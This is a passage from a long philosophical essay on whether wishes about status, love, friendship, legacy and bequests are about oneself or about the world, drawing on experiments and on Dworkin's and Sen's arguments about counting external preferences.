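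This is good evidence that status is not just a way of being liked. It is weaker evidence that people want status for itself, because status also brings influence, privileges and access to scarce resources. The clerks may have hoped the title would help them get their next job. People may also want others' admiration so that they can admire themselves. In an online experiment with 405 people, Bursztyn and colleagues asked some to describe an event that had made them proud and others to describe their media habits. The first group then showed less interest in vouchers for luxury clothes. If remembering a success can partly replace a designer label, some of the demand for the label was a wish for self-respect, which even Broad's solitary person could have.

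### Can we take status apart?

Suppose a man wants to earn more than his brother. "I want to earn more than my brother" sounds like a wish about himself, and "I want my brother to earn less than I do" sounds like a wish about his brother. Both wishes come true in exactly the same situations, and the man may have no view about which sentence describes him better, so the test of wording doesn't show whether his preference is about himself or his brother.

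A defender of the split could reply that the man has two preferences, one for a high income for himself and one for a low income for his brother. The formula seems to support this, since its second version has a separate term for each. But if the two preferences were really separate, the man would want his brother to be poor even if he himself had no hope of catching up, which is closer to spite than to ambition.

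A coin toss can show whether a man has separate wishes about his own income and his brother's, or a single wish about how the two compare. Suppose each brother will earn either $40,000 or $60,000. Under one arrangement, a single coin toss gives both of them the same income. Under the other, heads gives the man $60,000 and his brother $40,000, and tails gives them the reverse. Each brother has the same chances under both arrangements, so a man who simply added a wish about his own income to a wish about his brother's would not care which they used. But he will want different incomes if he loves winning, and equal ones if he hates being behind. In either case he cares about which incomes occur together, and no pair of separate wishes can represent that.

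There is some evidence that people are like this. In one experiment, participants disliked having fewer points than somebody else, even when the points were worth no money, but showed no sign of enjoying having more. People with those feelings would choose the coin that keeps the brothers equal.

A wish to rank above others also fails the test of exclusiveness, because it is about both the holder and other people and does not divide into a part for each. It doesn't fail the test of coverage in the same way, because it has a claim to both categories. The teacher's plain wish for respect fits the division better, because rewording it as a wish about his colleagues' opinions does not remove him from it, and it doesn't require anyone else to have less. It is still unclear whether being respected counts as something he undergoes.

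## Whose good do we want in love and friendship?

People who love someone want that person to do well, but it can be hard to tell whether their wishes are about themselves. It can be just as hard to tell with people who want high status, which means wanting to do better than others.

### Four wishes and a perfect substitute

Suppose Ruth has to work overseas for several years and leaves her four-year-old son, Daniel, with a carer. The carer is so good that Daniel will be exactly as healthy, happy and well brought up as he would have been with his mother. If Ruth wanted only for him to flourish, she could leave without regret. Most parents couldn't, so they must want something else too. Ruth may have four wishes at once.

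| What Ruth wants | For whose sake? | Does she get it if the carer takes over? |
|---|---|---|
| **Daniel to flourish** | His | Yes |
| **Her own child to flourish** | His, hers or both | Yes |
| **To be the person who looks after him** | His, hers or both | No |
| **Daniel to love her in return** | Mostly hers | Only if he goes on loving her |

The first wish is about the world. So is the second, if Daniel being hers only explains why Ruth cares so much. In that case the wish is self-referential in Broad's sense. The third is about Ruth, even if she has it for Daniel's sake. But if she wants to look after him only because she doubts that anyone else would do it well, the wish will disappear once she trusts the carer. The fourth is like the teacher's wish for respect, since it depends on what somebody else feels about her.

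Ruth can want to look after Daniel without thinking about who does it. When he cries at night, she gets up to hold him. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, discusses a similar example from the philosopher Matthew Boyle. A man who wants to learn the clarinet usually just wants to play it, and doesn't care whether he, of all people, joins the world's clarinettists. Boyle finds something self-involved in wanting to be one of them. If Ruth's husband reaches Daniel first, she may miss holding Daniel without minding that her husband helped instead. Her wish to hold Daniel is still self-directed, because her husband's holding him doesn't satisfy it, but it isn't vain.

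In Batson's experiments, people with high empathy were apparently content for a stranger's troubles to end without their help. Parents may well be different, since their lives might feel emptier if someone else helped their children, and few people would feel that way about a stranger.

### Including others in the self

Alternatively, people who are close may not fully separate their own good from each other's. The psychologists Arthur and Elaine Aron proposed that people in close relationships include the other person in the self, and in 1991 they and their colleagues published three experiments on the idea.

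In the first experiment, participants allocated money to themselves and to either a friend or a stranger. They favoured themselves less when the other person was a friend, whether or not they expected the friend to find out, so they weren't just hoping for thanks. In the second, participants pictured various things with themselves, their mother or someone they were less close to. They later remembered fewer of the things they had pictured with themselves or their mother than with the less close person, which suggests that they thought about their mother in much the same way as about themselves. In the third, married people had to say quickly whether various traits described them. They took longer over traits on which they differed from their spouse, as if they had briefly confused themselves with their spouse.

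The Arons and a colleague also devised a simple scale for measuring closeness. People choose which of seven pairs of circles, ranging from barely touching to almost completely overlapping, best represents their relationship. Their choices agree well with the results of much longer questionnaires about intimacy. Overlap also seems to be a matter of degree, since *Relationship Closeness as Including Other in the Self* reports that measures like the one based on reaction times can distinguish closer romantic relationships from less close ones.

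None of this shows that people lose track of whose good is whose. Someone can value a friend's money almost as much as her own and still know exactly which of them has it. A wife may hesitate over a trait because she is used to thinking about herself and her husband together.

### Is helping a friend helping oneself?

Cialdini and colleagues used the idea of overlapping selves to challenge Batson's evidence for altruism. They asked 90 students to describe a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close family member, then imagine that this person had just been evicted. The students chose how much help to offer, from nothing or a guide to local apartments up to a rent-free home. They also rated their empathic concern, using words such as "sympathetic" and "tender", and their sense of oneness with the person. The oneness score combined the circles with a question about how readily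 they would say "we".

| Average score | Near stranger | Acquaintance | Good friend | Close family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Help offered** (0 to 8.3) | 1.20 | 4.13 | 6.63 | 6.89 |
| **Empathic concern** (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 4.36 | 4.21 | 4.50 |
| **Oneness** (1 to 7) | 1.52 | 3.16 | 4.52 | 4.57 |

The students felt about as much empathy for an acquaintance as for a good friend, but they offered the friend far more help. After allowing for everything else the researchers measured, oneness accounted for 30 per cent of the differences in helping, and empathic concern for less than half of one per cent.

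A second study asked 74 students what they would do if the person died and left two children without a home. A third, with 263 students, repeated both stories and added one about someone who needed to make a phone call. Each time, students who felt more empathy offered more help, but once the researchers took oneness into account, empathy no longer made a significant difference, even for near strangers.

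Cialdini and colleagues concluded that helping someone close may not be selfless, because the helper sees part of herself in the other person. They called the motive "nonaltruistic" rather than egoistic, since they thought the contrast between selfish and selfless loses its meaning when people don't sharply distinguish themselves from others. They also noted that relatives share genes, so helping family can promote copies of one's own genes. But that may only explain why people came to care about their relatives, since Ruth wants Daniel to be well and probably never thinks about her genes.

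The oneness score in these studies may mostly measure how close a relationship is. People have many reasons to offer a spare room to a sister but not to a near stranger, including trust and family duty, and none of these requires them to confuse themselves with her. Cialdini and colleagues did check each type of relationship separately in all three studies, and empathy never mattered once they accounted for oneness. But most of these groups had only about 20 students, too few to detect a modest effect. Caring about someone could also cause the feeling of oneness rather than result from it. The students also only imagined helping, although the researchers point out that their other results matched those of experiments in which people expected to help for real.

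Batson's group replied with two experiments in which students could help a young woman in need, described as attending either their own university or a rival one. Those told to imagine her feelings, the usual empathy instruction, helped more even when she attended the rival university, and the researchers found no sign that a merging of self and other explained this. Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues were not persuaded and argued again, in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?*, that a proper test must account for all the plausible nonaltruistic motives at once. In 2002 Maner, Luce and colleagues attempted such a test with similar instructions in *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping*. Empathy was again associated with helping, but not after they controlled for oneness and unpleasant feelings.

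Batson also had a rival explanation for why people feel for strangers. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) suggests that people extend to strangers the instinct that makes parents look after children. This fits an experiment in which students felt more empathy for an injured child, dog or puppy than for an injured student. If people mainly felt for those they saw themselves in, the students should have felt the most empathy for the injured student.

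Further surveys may not settle the dispute, because it is unclear what people who feel at one with somebody are supposed to want. May (2011), in *Egoism, Empathy, and Self-Other Merging*, considers several possibilities. A helper might believe that she literally exists in two bodies, which would make helping the other person selfish. But hardly anyone believes this, and Cialdini and colleagues deny that they mean it. She might instead have a blurred idea of who is who, but then it is hard to explain why she drives across town to her friend's flat instead of looking after herself at home. The trip makes sense only if she wants something for a person she knows to be somewhere else, which makes her motive at least partly altruistic. Or she might believe that she and her friend are alike in some way, but then she still wants to help someone else.

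This seems right, and it matters for more than altruism. If Daniel were part of Ruth's self, her wish for him to flourish would be a wish about herself, and the line between the two kinds of preference would move whenever she grew closer to somebody. But parents don't treat a child's life as part of their own. A wonderful career for Ruth can't make up for Daniel's miserable childhood the way her good Tuesday can make up for her miserable Monday. Moran holds that a parent's happiness comes to depend partly on the child's, and that this is both joyful and frightening because the child has a separate life that nobody else can live for him.

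### Giving less to people further away

People don't simply divide others into those they love and everyone else. In 2006 Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin asked students to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, with the dearest friend or relative first and a mere acquaintance last. The students then made a series of imaginary choices that showed how much money they would give up so that a particular person on the list could have $75. The amount fell smoothly as the person's position on the list went down, and this curve fitted it well:

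*v* = *V* / (1 + *kN*)

Here *v* is the amount a student would give up for the person at position *N*, *V* is the amount she would give up for somebody at no distance, and *k* measures how steeply her generosity falls. If *V* is $75 and *k* is 0.05, for example, she gives up about $71 for the first person, $50 for the tenth and $12.50 for the hundredth. Psychologists call this social discounting and have since found similar curves in several countries.

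The curve shows how strongly people want something, not what they want, so there could still be two kinds of preference even though no point on the list separates concern for others from concern for oneself. The student may want each of the hundred people to have the money, which is a preference about the world in every case, and want it more for those she is close to. Her relation to them would then affect how much she wants this without being part of what she wants.

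An average can also hide sharp divisions. If every student gave generously to an inner circle and nothing to anyone else, but the circles differed in size, the average would still fall gradually.

The bigger difficulty is that in these choices a person gets the $75 only if the student gives something up, so she can't choose for the person to have the money without also being the one who provides it. A second set of questions could ask what she would pay to be the giver if the person would get $75 anyway, much as Crumpler and Grossman fixed the amount that a charity received. If the first curve fell gradually and the second dropped to almost nothing after a few close friends, we would know that people want those they love to do well and also want to have a part in it, and that closeness affects the two wishes differently.

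### Valuing one particular person

Ruth might accept a perfect substitute for herself, but not for Daniel. She would be horrified if somebody offered to replace him with another boy who would flourish a little more. Philosophers disagree about how to explain this.

In 2004, Harry Frankfurt described love as concern for the loved one's good for its own sake. The lover takes the other's interests as her own, so she gains when he does well and suffers when he does badly. Frankfurt thought that parents' love for their small children is the purest kind, and that it doesn't come from noticing how valuable the children are. Someone who wants to help the poor may not mind which poor person she helps, but a parent's concern is for one particular child.

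On this account, Ruth's love is mainly a preference about the world. It is directed at one particular boy, but that doesn't make it a preference about Ruth, just as wanting to save one particular forest isn't a preference about oneself. The account also makes it puzzling that she would mind leaving Daniel with the carer if his interests are as safe as ever.

David Velleman argued in 1999 that love is an awareness of another person's value that breaks down one's emotional defences against that person, rather than a wish. People usually want to help and be with those they love, but they may also love a relative whose company they can't bear. If Velleman is right, sorting Ruth's preferences would not tell us whether she loves Daniel, because her love gives rise to her preferences but isn't one of them.

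But Velleman located this value in a capacity that all persons share, so it is hard to see why Ruth should love Daniel in particular. Niko Kolodny argued in 2003 that the reason lies in their relationship. On his view, loving someone means valuing both the person and one's relationship with him, and seeing the relationship as a reason to value both. This explains why Ruth would not accept another boy in Daniel's place, since he would not be her son, and why she dreads leaving even if Daniel will be fine. She wants the relationship to go on, and the carer can't continue it for her.

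Of the three accounts, Kolodny's seems to explain Ruth's reluctance best. It is also the hardest to reconcile with a clean split between preferences about the world and preferences about oneself, because a relationship includes both people.

Moran adds that people who love someone usually want a response. Even someone who cuddles a baby or a pet hopes to see it enjoy being held, and adults generally want the people they love to love them back. They can't bring this about by themselves. If Ruth could make Daniel love her by giving him a pill, she would not get what she wants, because she wants the love to come from him.

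Love also requires the other person to have preferences of his own. Moran takes this point from John Rawls, who observed that a perfect altruist can get what he wants only if somebody else wants something independently. Suppose a couple are choosing a restaurant, and each wants only to eat wherever the other would like. Their preferences don't pick out any restaurant, so at least one of them needs an independent preference, such as wanting a curry.

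### A third kind, or a mixture?

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson treated wishes that connect oneself with a particular person as a separate category. They called the view that people sometimes want such things for their own sake "relationism", and counted it as neither egoism nor altruism. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, argues that we should instead ask who has to benefit for the wish to come true. In one of his examples, Milhouse wants to steal a kiss from Lisa and doesn't care whether she likes it. On this test his wish is egoistic, because only he has to benefit. In another, Nate wants to pull a woman out from under a car himself, although other people there could do it. His wish is altruistic because the woman has to benefit.

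May's test works for egoism and altruism, but it doesn't help separate preferences about oneself from preferences about the world. Nate's wish is altruistic, yet it is about what he does, and it wouldn't be satisfied if someone else carried out the rescue. May's third example, in which Liz wants a game of tennis that both she and her friend Tracy will enjoy, is harder. May is sure that this wish isn't egoistic and assumes that it is altruistic. But Liz wants more than for both of them to have fun, because she wouldn't get what she wanted if each of them had fun playing someone else.

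Friendship has the same structure. Suppose Ann could work in either of two offices. In the first, she would like Bill and Carl would like her, but neither feeling would be returned. In the second, she and Bill would like each other, and she and Carl would be indifferent to each other. In both offices, Ann likes one person and one person likes her. If she just had two separate wishes, to like somebody and to be liked by somebody, she wouldn't care which office she joined. But if she wants a friend, she will choose the second.

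Most of what people want in close relationships is therefore a mixture of the two kinds of preference. Ruth would still want Daniel to flourish if she could never see him again, and she might miss looking after him even if she knew he was thriving. These wishes are separate, since the carer can satisfy the first without satisfying the second. Her wish that she and Daniel should love each other can't be divided like this. It is partly about her, because another mother and son's love for each other would not satisfy it, but it is also about Daniel, because she wants him to feel that love for himself.

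## What do people want when they want a legacy?

Ruth's wish for Daniel's love can come true only while they are both alive. Other wishes can come true after the person who has them has died. A mother may want her children to prosper when she is gone, and a novelist may want people to go on reading her books. Unless they expect an afterlife, they can't want these things in order to see them happen. But their wishes may still be partly about themselves, because people can also want to be remembered or to have made a difference.

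### A will that nobody reads

In one of his cases against egoism, Broad described a man who makes a will. The man does not believe in life after death, and nobody will read the will while he lives. He therefore can't be hoping to watch his heirs enjoy the money, or to receive their thanks before he dies. Broad concluded that such experiences could not be the man's primary motive.

The man may still enjoy thinking about his will. The philosopher Allen Stairs (2008) imagines a father who disinherits his children out of spite, leaves everything to someone who already has plenty, and enjoys picturing the scene when they find out. But like Lincoln's peace of mind about the piglets, the father's pleasure depends on a separate wish for his children to lose the money.

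Broad thought several motives were still possible. The man may want power over what others do, as when a farmer leaves his land to a grandson on condition that the grandson never sells it. He may want people to think of him in a certain way. Or he may want his relatives, or an institution such as his old school, to do well. In Broad's terms, the first two desires are self-centred and the third is self-referential.

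### Can anything happen to the dead?

Wanting to write a will is self-directed because writing one is something a person does. Wanting to be remembered after death is harder to classify, because being remembered isn't something she does, and it seems she can undergo it only if things can happen to a person after she dies. Philosophers have mostly approached this by asking whether events after a person's death can benefit or harm her.

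Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that interests can't survive death, because an interest needs someone to have it, and after death there is nobody. *The interests of the dead* contrasts this with Joel Feinberg's view that some interests survive a person, much as her debts do. Feinberg understood harm as the invasion of an interest, and he thought the surviving interests include her reputation and her wishes for other people. The comparison with debts is imperfect, because an executor takes over the debts but nobody takes over a dead woman's interest in her good name.

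George Pitcher avoided this problem in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) by holding that the victim is the dead person as she was when alive. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* objects that this seems to require time travel. If Jimmy sells the late Mrs White's laundromat and squanders the money, he would have to harm her years earlier, while she was alive. Pitcher's answer was that nothing travels back in time. If the world ends during the next American president's term, the current president is already the second-to-last, though nobody knows it. In the same way, Jimmy's sale makes it true that Mrs White, while she lived, was a woman whose plans would come to nothing.

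On this view, as *Is Death a Harm?* points out, Mrs White was in a harmed condition from the moment she began to care about the laundromat. That is hard to accept if she was cheerful and successful all her life. Still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, placing the harm in the victim's lifetime is more promising than placing it at the time of the later event.

Walter Glannon objected that harm requires a real change for the worse in someone's body or mind, and that Jimmy's sale causes no such change in the living Mrs White. But this requirement rules out too much, because it implies that Nagel's deceived businessman, whose family and colleagues secretly despise him, is not harmed as long as he never finds out.

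Another objection starts from Parfit's view that people don't benefit when desires they no longer have are fulfilled. A man who wanted to be a poet at 15 but lost interest gains nothing if he becomes one at 50. The dead have only past desires, so perhaps nothing that happens after they die can matter to them. But unlike the would-be poet, Mrs White didn't change her mind. Parfit also noticed that some desires are not conditional on the person still having them, and most wishes about legacy are like this. Someone who makes a will wants her executors to follow it whether or not she still cares at the time.

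Parfit thought that events after death could matter to how well a life had gone. He answered the scope problem by counting only desires about one's own life. As Heathwood explains in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, Parfit thought that the fulfillment of such desires could depend on what happens after one has died, whereas Overvold's criterion rules this out. Parfit imagined an exiled parent who had tried hard to raise his children well. Unknown to him, their lives went badly, partly because of mistakes he had made in raising them, so his desire to be a successful parent was not fulfilled. Parfit thought that it would make no difference if the children's troubles came after the parent's death.

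This example separates two wishes that usually go together, a parent's wish for his children to prosper and his wish to be a successful parent. If the children lose everything because a bank collapses, the first wish has failed, but he may still have been a successful parent. If they lose everything by following his advice, both have failed. The wish to be a successful parent is self-directed, even though nobody can tell whether it has come true until long after he is dead.

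The wish to be remembered is harder to classify. Following Pitcher, we could say that someone who has it wants to be a person whom others will remember, which she can be while she is alive. But she can also be a person after whose death the number of stars will be even. Pitcher shows how later events can make something true of a living person, but he doesn't show which of these truths are really about her.

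### If nobody came after us

Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people value depends on others living on after them, which he calls the "afterlife". He asks readers to suppose that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days after they die. In a second scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, people become infertile, so humanity will die out without anyone dying early.

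Scheffler conjectures that people in these worlds would lose interest in much of what they do. There would be little point in starting a long search for a cure for cancer, and people might also care less about scholarship, political reform or even music. Yet everyone alive today will be dead in little more than a century, and this doesn't make us lose interest in the same way. Scheffler concludes that, in this respect, the existence of people not yet born matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love.

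Harry Frankfurt replied that many things, such as music and friendship, would be worth just as much without future generations. Susan Wolf suggested that people might find purpose in comforting and caring for each other. Scheffler is guessing how people would react, and his guess is most likely to be right about projects that aim at a future result. If a cancer researcher lost interest in her work, that might show only that she had wanted to cure people.

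His argument suggests that many preferences about oneself depend on the world going on. Suppose a woman is writing a history of her village. She might want people to read and care about the village's past even if somebody else writes the book, but see no point in writing it herself if nobody will be alive to read it. Unlike the daughter who wants to sing with her family, the historian has a separate wish about the world, but her wish about herself depends on it.

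### Why people leave money

Many people die with money they could have spent, but they may have been saving it in case they lived to 100 or needed a nursing home, rather than to leave it to anyone. Economists distinguish several reasons for wanting to leave something. *To Leave or Not to Leave* (Kopczuk and Lupton, 2007) calls the motive altruistic if it is concern for how well off the heirs will be, strategic if it is a wish to influence how they behave, and egoistic if it is simply a wish to die with some wealth.

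Kopczuk and Lupton studied the spending of single, retired Americans aged about 70 and over. They compared people with similar wealth, income and life expectancy, and assumed that those who spent unusually little were holding money back for a bequest. They estimated that about three quarters had a bequest motive, which reduced a person's spending by about 25 per cent. These people would leave 78 per cent of their wealth behind, roughly half of it because of the motive and the rest because they would not live long enough to spend it.

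Kopczuk and Lupton estimated that 79 per cent of people with children had a bequest motive, but so did 63 per cent of those without. The wish to leave something is therefore not just a wish for one's own children to do well, though childless people may be thinking of a niece or a church. How well off the children were made no significant difference, which Kopczuk and Lupton take to support their assumption that the motive is egoistic. The support is weak, because their estimates were imprecise and a loving parent may want to help a prosperous daughter too. They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a bequest motive from other reasons for holding on to wealth, such as status.

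Later estimates are mostly lower. Kaji and Manresa (2025), in *Why Do the Elderly Save?*, used changes in health to separate the motives. A man whose health fails at 85 expects fewer years of medical bills, so he has less reason to save for them but as much reason as ever to save for his heirs. Among better-off men, those whose health failed ran down their savings much faster than those who stayed healthy. Kaji and Manresa estimate that bequest motives explain 13 to 19 per cent of saving in old age, among both poorer and richer people. De Nardi, French and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?*, found that most households save more for medical costs than for bequests, but couples and richer households save more for bequests.

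Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not tell us what people want. In Kaji and Manresa's model, the satisfaction from leaving an estate of size *e* is

ϑ(*e* + *k*)^(1−ν) / (1 − ν)

where ϑ is the strength of the motive, *k* helps to set how wealthy a person must be before leaving money appeals to her, and ν controls how quickly extra money loses its value. The formula contains the size of the estate but not who gets it or what it does for them. It would be the same for a woman who wants her son to own a house and for one who wants to have been a good provider.

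Asking people is more direct. *Why Parents Play Favorites* (Light and McGarry, 2004) used a survey of American mothers, of whom 1,618 had wills. Only 128 planned to divide their estates unequally, and the interviewers asked them why. A quarter gave an altruistic reason, such as one child being poorer. Another quarter mentioned what a child did for them, and 10 per cent mentioned which children were biologically theirs. The rest seemed to intend an equal division after all, or gave no real reason ("It's nobody's business why").

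A mother who leaves money to reward the daughter who looks after her may be paying for care. *The Strategic Bequest Motive* (Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers, 1985) argued that parents often use bequests this way. If so, they want something for themselves while they are alive, and the legacy is only a means to it. The strategy works only if the children have some idea of what they stand to gain, so it can't explain the secret will in Broad's example.

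But the mother may think that her daughter deserves more. In *Bequest Division*, Lekfuangfu, Olivera and Van Kerm (2025) asked people in Belgium, France and Germany how an imaginary old man should divide his estate between two children. Respondents favoured a child most for having provided more care. They also tended to favour a poorer child, but not a harder-working one. Nobody was going to look after the respondents in return for their answers, so their generosity to the carer must have come from something like fairness or gratitude. Real parents may feel the same, so some bequests that look like payment may not be.

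The equal wills are harder to interpret. Altruism and payment for care both predict that parents will usually treat children differently, yet 92 per cent of the mothers with wills planned to treat their children equally. A mother might want her children to have equal shares, which is a preference about the world. She might also want to be a fair parent, or want her children to remember her as one.

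### Imagining how one will be remembered

In *How Will I Be Remembered?* (2015), the psychologists Zaval, Markowitz and Weber tried to strengthen people's wish for a legacy and measured the effect on charitable giving. About half of the 312 American participants wrote a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The others wrote nothing. All of them could then promise part of a possible $10 bonus to an environmental charity. Those who wrote the essay promised an average of $3.34, compared with $2.31 for the rest.

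The experiment doesn't establish that people give more when they want to be remembered, since nobody will be remembered for giving $3 to plant trees. The instructions also told people to think about how they would have a positive impact on future generations, which could make them care more about those generations as well as about their own reputations. The other group wrote no essay, so writing about any good deed might have had the same effect.

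Zaval and her colleagues measured the legacy motive by asking how far people agreed with three statements. One was about caring what future generations think of them, which is a concern for reputation. The other two were about leaving a positive legacy and a positive mark on society, which someone could want to do anonymously. The essay raised the average score from 4.19 to 4.47 out of 6, but the evidence that this increase explained the larger donations was inconclusive.

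Other experiments remind people that they will die. The Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy* describes research by Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, published in 2012, suggesting that such reminders make people think more about future generations. This evidence is doubtful. In Many Labs 4, published in 2022, 21 laboratories tried to repeat a classic study in which thinking about death made Americans keener to defend their country against criticism, and found no such effect. They did not test Wade-Benzoni's results, but her experiments rely on the same kind of brief reminder. The essay experiment is somewhat more trustworthy because it did not ask people to think about dying.

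Research on named gifts comes closer to the wish to be remembered, although the donors are usually alive to receive the recognition. In *Hey Look at Me* (2014), Dean Karlan and Margaret McConnell found that a promise of public recognition increased giving among donors to a Yale University service club. Donors might want their names published to encourage others to give, which would be a wish about the world. Karlan and McConnell tested this explanation in a laboratory experiment, found no evidence for it, and concluded that donors mainly wanted to look good.

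### The same gift with and without a name

Suppose a woman with no religious beliefs is deciding how to leave money for 20 hospital beds. The hospital can put her name on the ward or keep the gift anonymous, and the name will not affect the patients or attract other donors. Alternatively, a stranger might pay for the beds before she dies, so that the hospital no longer needs her money, and the hospital might still put her name on the ward by mistake. The table shows which outcomes would give her what she wants.

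| What she wants | Her gift, anonymous | Her gift, named | Stranger's gift, no name | Stranger's gift, her name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients to have the beds** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **To have provided the beds** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **People to remember her as generous** | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **People to remember her for what she really did** | No | Yes | No | No |

If she cares only about the patients, she won't mind which of the four happens. If she wants to have provided the beds herself, she won't care about the name, but she will be disappointed if the stranger pays first. So choosing anonymity doesn't show that a wish is purely about the world. It may even show that the wish is about herself, since a woman who insists on anonymity when the name would do no harm perhaps wants to be modest.

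We can also compare her wish for a reputation with her wish to help by asking how many beds she would give up to have her name on the ward. If she would accept 18 beds with her name instead of 20 without it, being remembered is worth at least two beds to her. Researchers could survey people making real wills and ask them the same question.

The wish to be remembered for what she really did is the hardest to divide. Giving the beds and being thought generous aren't enough to satisfy it, because people might admire her for a gift she never made. They have to remember her *for* the beds. She may be glad to have given them even if nobody ever knows, but she wouldn't value credit for a stranger's gift.

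## Should preferences about other people's lives be counted?

Ruth and the hospital donor both want things for other people. A council, or a company training a chatbot, may have to act on thousands of people's preferences at once, and must then decide whether to count wishes like theirs alongside the wishes of the people whose lives are affected.

### Three to one, or one to one?

Suppose Ann and Bob both want the last place on a nursing course. Carla and Dev have nothing to gain either way, but would like Ann to have it. If all four preferences count equally, Ann wins three to one. If only the applicants' own preferences count, they tie, and the college has to toss a coin or find out who wants the place more.

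The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1977 for the second way of counting. As the Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* explains, he distinguished personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. He thought the appeal of a utilitarianism that tries to satisfy as many preferences as possible was that it treats people as equals. But if Carla's and Dev's wishes count, Bob's chances depend partly on how much other people like him. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, since Ann's wish counts once for herself and again through her supporters.

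Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), defends the idea with a story about a woman called Sarah. Nobody would accept a constitution that gave her preferences twice the weight of anyone else's. But suppose the constitution treats everyone alike, and many people love Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If the constitution counts their wishes too, Sarah gets much the same advantage as she would under the unfair one.

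Dworkin also imagines a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied. Utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so Dworkin thinks they contradict themselves if they try to satisfy this one. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) doubts that there is a contradiction. If the Nazi got his way, it would be because this satisfied the most preferences, not because he was right. That seems correct, but Jews would still have fewer of their preferences satisfied.

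Chang (2000) points out in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that giving external preferences less weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that if a small sect's services were banned, each of its ten members would lose 100 units of satisfaction, while 5,000 neighbours who dislike the sect would gain one unit each. The total gain would be 5,000 and the total loss 1,000. If the neighbours' dislike counts for only a tenth as much, the gain falls to 500, which is less than the loss. But with 50,000 such neighbours the gain is 5,000 again, so only a weight of zero protects the sect however many neighbours dislike it.

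### Does ignoring a wish undercount its holder?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to Dworkin's argument in a 1979 article, which appears in Nino's collection *Rights* (1992). He took up Dworkin's example of a man who doesn't swim but supports a swimming pool for people who do. The swimmer's and the non-swimmer's preferences are separate, and each counts once. Hart thought leaving out the non-swimmer's would be "undercounting", which is presumably just as bad as double counting.

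Dworkin replied that preferences differ from votes. If Carla had a single vote and gave it to Ann, discarding that vote would leave Carla with no influence. But a utilitarian adds up all of Carla's preferences, so her wishes for her own health, home and career keep their full weight whether or not her wish for Ann counts. He also explained that he meant "double counting" only as a summary of his argument.

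This reply works well for someone like Carla, who wants plenty for herself, but less well for a woman who wants little except that her children and neighbours flourish. If her external preferences don't count, she has less influence over what happens than a selfish person whose wishes are equally strong.

Hart also argued that some external preferences are objectionable because of their content, not because they are about other people. He thought the wishes of heterosexual liberals with nothing to gain may have been decisive when England legalised sex between men in 1967. It would be odd to complain that counting these wishes failed to treat anyone as an equal.

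Dworkin answered that people may vote and campaign for what they think is just. If they couldn't, a democracy would have no welfare programmes, foreign aid or conservation for later generations. But he argued that a reform's popularity doesn't make it just. The case for the 1967 reform would have been as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had wanted it.

That answer requires a way of deciding what is just besides adding up preferences, so a system that has only people's preferences can't use it. If such a system ignored external preferences, it would ignore the wish for malaria to disappear. People with malaria can ask for a cure themselves, so this might not matter much. But people who will be born in 2150 can't ask for anything yet, so ignoring wishes about future generations would matter a great deal.

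### Leaving out only the hostile preferences

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion. According to Chang, Harsanyi would leave out "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" but keep people's wishes for their families and friends to do well. He thought that our obligations to others rest on general goodwill, which can't oblige us to help one person hurt another out of spite. In his view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, except for the malicious part of his personality.

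Armstrong reached a similar position when considering how to combine the utility functions of a whole population. Adding up all preferences could give a majority too much power. Removing all preferences about other people would also remove most preferences about social and cultural systems, including the wish for others to have basic rights. So he proposed removing only preferences for other people to suffer. A preference for punishing a criminal would still count if the aim was to deter others or give the victim retribution, but not if it was justice in the abstract.

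The three rules give different results for Ann and Bob, depending on why Carla and Dev take sides.

| Rule | Carla and Dev are fond of Ann | Carla and Dev dislike Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Count every preference** | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| **Count only personal preferences** | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| **Leave out hostile preferences** | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

With only one place and two applicants, Ann gets it exactly when Bob doesn't, so asking Carla which of them she prefers won't tell the college whether she is fond of Ann or dislikes Bob. The college could ask what she would want if there were two places. She would mind Bob having the second one if she dislikes him, but not if she is only fond of Ann.

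Harsanyi's rule doesn't help Bob if Ann is simply more popular. It may not protect the sect either, because some neighbours may want the ban out of a sincere belief that the services endanger the worshippers' souls. Hart noted that people who impose their views on a minority may even do so out of concern for its members. Chang reports that Harsanyi later agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

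### Sen's paradox

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) shows that even a very small amount of individual liberty can conflict with what everybody wants. Liberty here means having the final say over a few private matters, whatever other people prefer. Sen's example is whether to sleep on one's back or belly, which should be up to the sleeper even if most of the community is "nosey" enough to have a view.

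In Amartya Sen's best-known example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which either a prude or a lewd man might read. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than have the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would like even more to see the prude shocked by it.

| | Prude | Lewd man |
|---|---|---|
| **First choice** | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it |
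| **Second choice** | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| **Third choice** | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

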